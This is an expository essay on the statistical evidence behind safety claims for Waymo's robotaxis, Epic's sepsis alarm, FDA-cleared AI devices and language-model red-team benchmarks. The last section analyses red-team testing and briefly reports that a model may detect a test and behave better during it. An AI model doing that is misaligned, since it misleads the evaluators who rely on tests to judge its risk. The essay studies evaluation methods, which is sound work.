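Waymo's cars had three serious crashes over the whole record, and human drivers would have been expected to have 58. That difference is large enough to rule out parity with human drivers, but three crashes are too few for much finer comparisons. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Human drivers would have had about ten in Los Angeles, so zero is strong evidence of a lower crash rate there. In Atlanta they would have had about two, and an ordinary human fleet would have a 15% chance of covering the same distance without one.

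Small counts also weaken claims against Waymo. A report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans put Waymo's rate of crashes with a death or serious injury at 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. The newsletter Changing Lanes points out that a single incident makes up a third of the evidence for that figure. If the count is three, the long-run average could be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, and the ratio anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4.

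The record does not yet show whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even if no one had died in a crash with a Waymo, cars no safer than human drivers would have a 5.2% chance of matching that record, so the evidence would fall just short of the usual 5% standard. One death, whoever was at fault, would raise the distance needed to meet that standard to about 435 million miles. The national rate is also only a rough guide because it includes freeways and country roads. Waymo says it does not have enough miles for a statistically significant result, and it does not report deaths separately.

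Kalra and Paddock were therefore right about deaths, though fleets have grown much faster than their examples assumed. When Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, Philip Koopman wrote in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show it was no worse than the average American driver. He was extrapolating from the fleet of the time, and in the first half of 2026 alone Waymo added more than 90 million miles. If its cars cause 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, a study would need roughly 580 million miles for a good chance of proving any improvement. At the 2026 pace, Waymo would reach that in less than two more years. But it is driving these miles with paying passengers on public streets, and Kalra and Paddock argued that nobody could drive them before release.

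### Counting the evidence from before the road test

The mileage calculations assume that nothing is known about the car beforehand. In practice, engineers have driven it in simulation and checked its emergency systems before it goes near a public road. Conservative Bayesian inference gives some weight to that earlier work. Ordinary Bayesian methods need a starting belief about every possible failure rate, and when failures are very rare the answer depends heavily on details that nobody can justify. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask the assessor only for a target death rate, a degree of confidence that the car already meets it, and a lowest conceivable rate, since tyres and engines can always fail. Many starting beliefs fit those answers, and the method uses the one that gives the least support to the claim.

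In their example the target is a death rate a hundred times lower than that of human drivers, and the claim to prove is that the car is at least as safe as they are. With no deaths on the record, the worst case has two possibilities: either the car only just meets the target, or it is very slightly worse than a human driver. An assessor who is 90% confident in the target starts with odds of 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1, so the road test has to multiply the odds by 2.11. Each mile without a death raises them slightly, and the distance needed is

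n = ln(2.11) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 69 million miles,

a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. An assessor who is only 10% confident starts with odds of 1 to 9 and has to multiply them by 171, which takes 476 million miles.

So most of the saving comes from the 90%, which is a strong belief to hold about a car that has never driven on a public road. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on how often similar systems, verified in similar ways, turned out to be as good as intended, but few such records exist. They also hope that conventional methods could verify a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car without relying on machine learning. However, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, point out that nobody can estimate how effective such a subsystem is independently of the particular car it monitors.

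The method is also very sensitive to a single death. Under the same theorem, one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The lowest conceivable rate in the example is one death in 10¹⁵ miles, and after a death the worst case is that a good car has this rate. A death would then be nearly impossible for a good car, so it is strong evidence that the car is not good.

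Another difficulty is that logs may record an error by a car's safety monitor without recording whether it braked for nothing or failed to brake. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that using such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to be cautious.

### New software and new cities

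All these calculations assume that the car and the roads stay the same, so that every mile carries the same risk. Waymo's record pools miles from every software release since the service began. The company defends this as normal in road safety research and correctly says that smaller groups of miles would give weaker statistics, but the pooled record does not isolate the risk of the current version, which is the one passengers ride in.

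Suppose a release stays in service for ten weeks and the fleet drives four million miles a week, roughly Waymo's pace in early 2026. Over those 40 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about 150 injury crashes, eight serious ones and, at the national rate, less than half a death. The company could therefore check each release for its effect on injuries but not on deaths, because the release would be out of service long before there was enough evidence.

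How much an old record helps a new version depends on how sure the assessor is that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculated this for a car that had driven 69 million miles with no deaths. If the assessor is certain, the update needs no further testing. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million more miles, and at 80% about 170 million, which is more than the original version needed. This is because the assessment of the original relied on a 90% belief that it met the target, while the assessment of the update relies only on the assessor's opinion of how it compares with its predecessor.

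The same figures apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city. Waymo's results are somewhat reassuring, because its injury-crash rate varies little between cities, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The human benchmark varies much more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The difference between the 90% reduction in San Francisco and the 65% reduction in Los Angeles is therefore due more to the human drivers than to the cars, and someone planning for a new city would do better to use Waymo's own rate than the percentage reduction.

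Either forecast could fail in conditions very different from those in the record. None of the cities in the record has much snow, but the expansion plans listed in BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* include Detroit. The published comparison also leaves out freeways. In October 2025, as Understanding AI recounts, a routing error sent a Waymo not approved for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. A car trying to get round it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The two people in the truck complained of back pain but declined to go to hospital.

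### The school-bus recall

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo's cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles when the software release of 20 August 2025 changed how they predict what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes judged that a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus was blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out. The feature had caused no such trouble before the predictions changed, so the danger came from the combination, as it did with MCAS on the 737 MAX.

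According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, the first known case was on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. Because no car had hit anyone, the fault did not affect any of the crash rates, which would have looked excellent throughout the weeks when the cars were driving past school buses.

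Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass stopped school buses. The comparison is fair, but the fault was in every car in the fleet, so it could endanger children on many more streets than one careless driver would.

The update did not end the problem. The Austin school district counted 19 incidents, and according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, five of them came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo said that software updates were in place. Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the update, but that cannot explain a case on 12 January 2026, described in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo stopped correctly and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether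 this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No" and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. An assessment of the driving software alone would have missed this failure, because the configured system includes the remote workers who answer the car's queries.

### Staged expansion and safety cases

Koopman's objections go beyond the shortage of miles. In a 2026 exchange with a reader, he called Waymo's safety claims overstated and said that, even if true, they would not apply to other companies. He expects it to take years before anyone knows the net effect at scale. Until then, he thinks, the public will judge robotaxis one incident at a time and will not accept a good average as an excuse for putting schoolchildren in danger. His charge of overstatement is hard to reconcile with the insurance institute's results on injuries, but he is right about deaths.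 Events also support his view of the public. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another driver had struck her. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) recounts the settlement and fine that followed, and General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024.

Driverless car companies usually respond to the shortage of evidence by expanding in stages, starting with a few cars in an easy area and adding more as the record grows. Bishop and colleagues formalize this with a "confidence horizon", the amount of future driving over which the chance of an accident stays below an agreed limit. Each accident-free mile extends the horizon, but a growing fleet uses up the extra miles faster, so the company has to restrain its growth to stay within the limit. A fleet that doubles its mileage every year will drive about as far in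 the next year as in all previous years combined. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who started with almost no knowledge could give such a fleet only even odds of avoiding an accident over the next year, even if it has had none so far.

Staged expansion limits the harm an unsafe car can do, but its early stages reveal little about rare dangers. A car ten times as deadly as a human driver would have a 90% chance of completing a million-mile pilot without killing anyone. People on the pilot's streets bear the risk while the company collects evidence, so the first stage needs a justification that does not come from driving.

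Waymo relies on its safety case to argue that its cars are safe enough, and says its crash statistics were never meant to show this. The company evaluates each release against acceptance criteria before approving it, then uses the road record to check that this process works. For deaths, it also cites simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such simulations can show that the software avoids the kinds of crashes human drivers have, but they do not cover new kinds that driverless cars might cause, such as the one on US 101.

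Under this argument, the 271 million miles are evidence about how Waymo approves software, and only indirectly about the next release. That is a sensible way to use the record, and the steady reduction in injuries over many releases supports it. The August 2025 release, which went into service with the school-bus fault, is also evidence about the approval process. Waymo found and corrected the fault within about two months of the first known case.

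## A sepsis alarm that did worse in hospital use than its developer reported

Waymo's early driving record predicted its later rate of injury crashes well, but the developer's figures for the Epic Sepsis Model were a much poorer guide to its performance in hospitals. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about a third of the patients who die in US hospitals have it. Prompt treatment saves lives, but the early signs are vague and doctors miss many cases.

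Epic Systems makes the medical-records software that more than half of US hospitals use. In 2018 it added a sepsis model, which gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare Innovation, the company developed the model on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Each hospital chooses a threshold, and a score above it alerts staff to consider treating the patient for sepsis.

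The alarm's sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases it catches. A hospital can raise it by lowering the threshold, but this also produces more false alarms. Alert burden is the work that alerts create for staff. Researchers often express it as the number of patients someone must check to find one real case. The AUC, or area under the curve, does not depend on which threshold the hospital chooses. The curve plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Tossing a coin would give 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

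### The 2021 evaluation

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened to 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of their 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUC was 0.63.

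With the threshold set at 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model triggered alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case. The model caught 33% of the cases, compared with the 18% that an alarm flagging the same share of patients at random would have caught. Of the patients with sepsis it flagged, 183 had not received timely antibiotics, and these are the patients an alert could most plausibly have helped.

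Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to catch as many possible cases as it can, and that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it. It also pointed out that the model would probably have identified those 183 patients. The objection about the threshold is reasonable for the number of alerts, but it cannot explain the low AUC. The 183 patients matter too, though the model flagged 38 hospitalisations for each of them.

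### What counted as sepsis

Karandeep Singh, one of the study's authors, did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he explained that Epic and his team had defined sepsis differently. Epic counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Epic had therefore measured how well the model predicted the sepsis that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised it, but hospitals wanted help with the cases that doctors were missing.

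The choice of sepsis definition alone can make a large difference to a model's measured performance. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a newer version of the model on 198,494 hospital visits at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States. The AUC was 0.94 under a definition based on Medicare's quality measure, 0.89 under the international consensus definition, Sepsis-3, and 0.85 under the CDC's surveillance definition. The patients and the model's scores were the same each time, but the number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 depending on the definition.

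### Inputs that reveal what doctors suspect

The original model also used antibiotics as an input. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture and antibiotics, these orders go into the patient's record and the risk score rises. The resulting prediction is often right but comes too late to be useful.

The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes another Michigan study, which measured this effect in 77,000 adult patients. When the researchers included predictions from every stage of the hospital stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62% when they used only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. A warning would have been most valuable before anyone had ordered a blood culture, but when the researchers used only predictions made before then, the figure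 was 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

### The revised model

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the critical study appeared, and it released that version in 2022. The new model uses the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis and combines many small decision trees, whereas the old one used a single weighted formula. Hospitals can also train it on their own patients' data.

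The Mass General Brigham study was one of three evaluations of the new version that appeared in 2026. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered four health systems, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) covered three hospitals around Boston. The table gives their results under Sepsis-3.

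| Evaluation | Hospital stays or visits | Trained on local patients? | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | 227,091 | Yes | 0.82 to 0.92 | 60% (set by the researchers) | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues, Mass General Brigham | 198,494 | Yes | 0.89 | 82% | 11.4% |
| Tuttle and colleagues, Tufts Medicine | 31,951 | No | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

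This time the developer's figures, 0.83 to 0.86, predicted performance in hospitals fairly well. The four-system study also ran the old version on the same patients, and the new one did better at every site. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, the AUC fell by 0.03 at most, so the revision seems to have largely fixed the problem with the inputs. The Mass General Brigham results are less clear. The AUC held up for predictions made before orders for blood cultures or antibiotics, but dropped to 0.75 for those made before the first order for lactate, another blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis.

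Most alerts are still false, because sepsis is rare. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, which had the highest AUC in the four-system study, 18 in every 1,000 patients in the analysis had sepsis. The alarm flagged about 11 of them and roughly 40 of the other 982, so about four in five flagged patients did not have sepsis.

Tuttle and colleagues argue that even these figures overstate the model's performance. For a patient who developed sepsis, they had counted the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole stay. An analyst can apply that rule only after learning who developed sepsis and when. When the researchers instead judged the score each hour by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. The four-system study found a smaller drop for individual predictions,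 to an AUC between 0.75 and 0.85 over 12 hours, so the size of the effect depends on the method and perhaps on local training.

An alarm with modest accuracy may still help patients. In a randomised trial at MetroHealth, published before the new version came out, emergency patients whose doctors could see the warnings received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital than patients who had usual care. Because the AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, a trial like this one is needed to show whether using the ranking helps them.

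In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version, while 95 had the new one.

### Different patients and later months

The AUC also depends on which patients a hospital treats. Ranking patients by risk is fairly easy in an emergency department, which sees sprained ankles as well as septic shock, and harder in intensive care, where nearly everyone looks very ill. At Mass General Brigham, the new model's AUC for predictions over the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports a similar pattern across nine hospitals and more than 800,000 patient encounters, with the old model doing worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once.

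Patients can change within a single hospital too. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts as COVID-19 arrived. From three weeks before a health system's first case to three weeks after it, the share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients by then, but 43% more alerts. Michigan's nurses complained, and the hospital paused the alarm in April 2020. The study did not measure accuracy, and some of the increase must have been appropriate, since hospitals had cancelled routine operations and their remaining patients were sicker. But the threshold Michigan had chosen for its usual patients now produced more alerts than its staff could manage.

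Such changes are a form of drift, in which a model's performance moves away from its tested level as conditions change. Drift can also be gradual. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) cites an analysis by the news site STAT that found the predictive value of Epic's algorithm had dropped significantly over time. Dutta and colleagues found no drift in the new version, but their study lasted less than six months.

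The alarm can alter the data that researchers use to judge it. Unlike some language models, the sepsis model behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it, but doctors may respond to its alerts. Researchers identify Sepsis-3 cases in medical records by looking for a culture order and antibiotics. If an alert leads a doctor to order both, the alert may then count as a correct prediction. Dutta and colleagues avoided this by hiding the scores from clinicians. In the four-system study the alerts were live, but the share of patients with sepsis did not change when the new version arrived, which suggests the effect was small.

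### Equal test scores, different models

A model can also score well in testing but do worse in use because of how developers select it. Developers usually train a model on part of their data and test it on a part held out from training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could return many models with nearly the same held-out score. The developer gets one of these models more or less by chance and cannot tell from the score which one it is.

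One of their experiments used a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. They trained 15 versions on the records of US veterans, using three similar network designs with five random seeds each. (The seed sets arbitrary details of training, such as the model's starting values.) On held-out data, all 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on the researchers' measure of accuracy.

The researchers then shifted the time of day of every entry in the test records, and in a further test they also removed blood tests not directly relevant to kidney injury. These changes should have little effect on a model that relies on the patient's physiology. But hospital staff take most routine samples in the morning and extra samples at other times from patients they are worried about, so the timing is a clue to their judgment. On the altered records, the scores were lower and much more spread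 out. Two versions that differed only in their random seed each reversed many of their decisions when the records were altered, mostly for different patients.

The antibiotics in Epic's first model are a different kind of problem because they reveal the doctor's judgement, and a model may need such an input to get the best held-out score. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. In the kidney experiment, by contrast, a version trained without time stamps matched the others on held-out data. The developers could have used a model that ignored the clock without losing accuracy, but the usual test gave them no reason to choose it.

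The results of such a stress test therefore apply to one trained model, not to the method that produced it. This matters for Epic's new version because each hospital that trains it locally ends up with its own model. The good results at Mass General Brigham are direct evidence about the model trained there, but weaker evidence about one trained in another state. Epic's decision trees may vary less than the kidney models, which were neural networks, but a hospital would have to test its own copy to find out.

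### Recalls of AI medical devices

Few medical AI products receive as much outside scrutiny as Epic's alarm, but recalls provide rougher evidence about many more of them. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, to its recall database in November 2024. Nearly all were cleared through the 510(k) route, which requires a manufacturer to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market but does not require a prospective test on patients.

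Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), some of them several times, for a total of 182 recall events. Of these events, 109 involved errors in diagnosis or measurement, and 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general. The 43% is a share of recall events, not of devices. The researchers estimated that 3.4% of devices had a recall within one year and 8.2% within five.

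Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 4.7. This suggests that testing on patients finds faults before release, but a later study weakens the case. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices that had no clinical performance study and 2.6% of those that had one. After adjusting for other features, the researchers estimated that a typical device had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty in both estimates was far larger than the gap. Devices that combined software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, against 2.1% for software alone. Lee and colleagues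 did not adjust for that difference, and it may account for part of their result.

Recall counts also leave out a lot. Lee and colleagues could not count software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls. If a hospital never measures a model's accuracy, the model can gradually become less accurate there without giving anyone a reason to recall it.

### Changes approved in advance

Manufacturers can correct drift by retraining a model, but they ordinarily need a new FDA submission for each significant change to a device, as McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains. As an alternative, the FDA lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan along with the original device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended modifications,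 the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without seeking approval each time.

Suppose a company sells a sepsis alarm and wants to retrain it every year. Its plan might specify which patients' records it will use and the lowest acceptable AUC and sensitivity on a fresh sample. The company might also commit to keeping the old version if the new one falls short. By approving this procedure, the FDA would also be approving models that do not exist yet. This can reasonably extend an assessment to later versions, provided that the tests in the plan can distinguish a good version from a bad one. The kidney experiment suggests that a minimum AUC on held-out data is not enough. The company could add tests like those of D'Amour and colleagues, such as shifting the time stamps to see whether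 the predictions change.

Such a plan covers the manufacturer's changes to the device. It would not have prevented the surge of alerts in 2020, when the patients changed and the software stayed the same. It also applies only to products that go through FDA review.

### Who can afford to check

The four-system study recommends that each hospital validate the model on its own patients. In its results, catching 60% of sepsis cases required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25 would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and produced more alerts than needed to catch 60% at Emory. A hospital can find the right threshold by validating the model locally, and can detect drift by repeating the checks.

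Many hospitals do not run such checks. According to ONC, the US health IT agency, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Researchers at the University of Minnesota found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias, and that hospitals with more money and expertise were more likely to do so. Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* gives higher figures for 2024, with 82% assessing accuracy and 79% monitoring models after deployment. The 61% counts only hospitals that checked most or all of their models, which may explain some of the difference. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that local testing was also more common at hospitals that had built their own tools, so the hospitals that depend most on a vendor's figures are often the least likely to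 check them.

Small hospitals also have few sepsis cases, an obstacle that more money would not remove. The Mass General Brigham study included two critical access hospitals (a US category of small, mostly rural hospitals), which together had 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months. If one of them had half of those cases and measured a sensitivity of 60%, the true figure could be anywhere from about 46% to 73%. Detecting a moderate decline would take years, and by then the hospital might have a different version of the model.

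Requiring local validation would therefore make the hospitals with the fewest staff and the least data do testing that the vendor did not. The model may rank their patients more accurately, since it has tended to do better where fewer patients are severely ill, and it achieved an AUC of 0.86 at Tufts with no local training. These results are encouraging, but a particular hospital can't tell from them where to set its threshold. The two critical access hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study got an answer because they belonged to a large system with its own research team. An independent rural hospital would need a vendor, a regulator or a group of similar hospitals to pool the data and do the analysis for it.

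## Language-model safety tests: what a result with no failures proves

A small hospital may see too few sepsis cases to check its alarm. Developers of language models have a similar problem, because a well-trained model gives harmful answers so rarely that a test may find none. In a typical safety test, developers send the model a fixed set of harmful requests and count how often it complies. If a model refuses all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set, the zero-failure bound used for aircraft puts its failure rate on prompts of this kind below 0.57%, or one in 174, with 95% confidence.

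Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much the clean result should change the view of an assessor who is unsure whether the model is dangerous. The change can be large or almost zero, depending on how often a dangerous model would fail.

### How much a clean result changes the odds

Suppose the assessor is weighing two hypotheses. If the risk is elevated, the model gives a harmful answer to a share p_u of prompts, and if the risk is acceptable, to a smaller share p_s. Kaur mostly sets p_s at half of p_u, because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. Dividing the chance of n clean prompts in a row under elevated risk, (1 − p_u)^n, by the same chance under acceptable risk, (1 − p_s)^n, gives the likelihood ratio,

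Λ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n.

By Bayes' rule, the assessor multiplies the odds of elevated risk by the ratio Λ. If Λ is 1, the odds are unchanged, and if it is near 0, the test result is strong evidence that the risk is acceptable.

To separate a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000 with AdvBench,

Λ = (0.999 / 0.9995)^520 ≈ 0.77.

An assessor who started out 50% sure that the risk was elevated would still be 44% sure after seeing no failures. This result is weak evidence because even a model with the higher rate would produce it 59% of the time.

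The same 520 refusals mean much more when the rates in question are 1% and 0.5%. The ratio is then 0.07, and the assessor's 50% falls to 7%. To find how many clean prompts would reduce the odds to a chosen fraction τ, set Λ equal to τ and solve for n:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)].

At a rate of 1%, it takes 138 prompts to halve the odds of elevated risk and 458 to cut them tenfold. For rare harms the formula is close to −ln τ / (p_u − p_s), so a harm ten times rarer needs ten times as many prompts.

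Kaur derives τ from how bad a mistake would be. If releasing a dangerous model would be L times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the odds of elevated risk are O before the test, the assessor should approve the release only if Λ is at most 1/(L × O). For a regulator who starts from even odds and sets L at 100, Λ must be at most 0.01. That takes 915 prompts without a failure at a rate of 1%, 9,204 at 1 in 1,000 and 92,097 at 1 in 10,000.

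The ratio compares only the two failure rates the assessor chose. A test with no failures may favour a rate of 0.5% over 1%, but someone still has to decide whether 0.5% is acceptable.

### Harms too rare for a benchmark

There is a limit to how many different prompts anyone can write, run and check. If the limit is N, and r is the ratio of p_s to p_u, the lowest harm rate at which a clean result can reach the target is about

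p_min = −ln τ / [N(1 − r)].

Kaur takes N to be 100,000. With r and τ both at one half, p_min is about one in 72,000. For a rarer harm, even 100,000 refusals in a row would not halve the odds. The choice of N is a judgement about budgets, and a developer who could afford a million prompts would lower p_min tenfold. But harms rarer than p_min can still matter a great deal. At a rate of one in 72,000, a service that received a million dangerous requests a day would comply with about 14 of them.

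Nobody knows which harms have rates below the limit. The rates at which models give real help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons are disputed and mostly unmeasured, and Kaur does not claim that they are below it. If they are, Kaur argues, the field should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

A single failure has a different effect. If the model fails on exactly one of the n prompts, the likelihood ratio is

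(1/r) × [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^(n − 1).

For AdvBench and rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the ratio for one failure is 1.54, which raises the assessor's probability of the higher rate from 50% to 61%. A result with no failures would have lowered it by only six points. As the harm becomes rarer, the ratio for one failure approaches 2 and the ratio for no failures approaches 1. For rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, the ratios are 1.95 and 0.97, so one harmful answer is much stronger evidence than 520 refusals.

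With 520 prompts, finding no failures and finding a single failure carry equal weight as evidence at a failure rate of about 1 in 750. At higher rates, finding no failures carries more weight, and Kaur calculates that at 1% it carries 1.4 times as much. This comparison is easy to misread because both results are then evidence for the lower rate. A model with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times in 520 prompts, so even a single failure is fewer than expected.

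Sometimes the assessor wants to know whether a model can produce a certain output at all, such as working instructions for a nerve agent. One failure that testers can reproduce nearly settles that question, but a run with no failures provides almost no evidence. If the chance of a false alarm is 5%, the likelihood ratio for an observed failure is 20. (Kaur warns against comparing this 20 with the 0.77 above, since they apply to different questions.) *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same question with an algorithm that searches the branches of a model's possible answers that are most likely to turn harmful. The algorithm computes a proven lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer to a given prompt, even when that probability is extremely small. A bound above zero proves that the risk exists, but failing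 to find a useful bound does not prove that the risk is absent.

### Why a discriminating test beats a larger one

Skilled testers rephrase a request, build on the model's earlier replies and try again, rather than working through a fixed list. Kaur extends the formula to such attacks by replacing the harm rates with q₁, the chance that an attack works on a dangerous model, and q₀, the chance that it works on an acceptable one. If n separate attacks all fail, the likelihood ratio is [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n.

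Suppose an attack would work on 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed attempt gives a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, which cuts the odds of elevated risk ninefold. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to cut the odds by the same amount at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. Now suppose the attack also works on 85% of acceptable models. Each failed attempt then gives a ratio of only two-thirds, and five failures cut the odds by a factor of 7.6, less than a single failure did in the first case. If the attack works equally often on both kinds of model, its failure is no evidence at all. These success rates are invented, but they show why the "attack success rate" that researchers usually publish is not enough to judge a test.

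To measure q₁, testers need a reference model that they know to be dangerous. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. The measurement will also overstate the test's ability to catch dangerous models if the assessed model, unlike the reference model, detects the test and behaves better during it. Estimating q₀ is harder because testers would need another model that they know to be acceptable.

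Testers can also miscount attempts. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each adapted to the previous reply, has carried out one trial. Counting the messages as a hundred independent trials would make a result with no failures look far stronger than it is.

### An audit of eight test suites

Kaur applied these calculations to eight widely used suites. The table covers five of them and includes figures that Kaur does not give, calculated with the same formulas.

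| Suite | Prompts | 95% upper bound after a clean run | Chance of a clean run if the true rate is 1 in 100 | Chance of a clean run if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.19% | 8.1% | 77.9% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 4.3% | 73.1% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 1.8% | 67.0% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59.4% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 0.14% | under 0.1% | 12.2% |

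A model that causes harm on 1% of prompts has less than a 5% chance of passing a 299-prompt test with no failures, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many prompts. For a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, the same assurance requires 2,995 prompts, and none of the suites has that many. Kaur concludes that the suites work for common harms, so critics who call safety benchmarks worthless have gone too far, but that the suites are orders of magnitude too small for rare harms.

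The suites are worse at comparing two models. If one model fails on 1% of prompts and another on 0.5%, a comparison has a 23% chance of detecting the difference on AdvBench, 15% on XSTest and 59% on SafetyBench. An 80% chance would take about 3,700 prompts per model. These suites can therefore rarely support a developer's claim that a new version is twice as safe as the last one, even when the claim is true.

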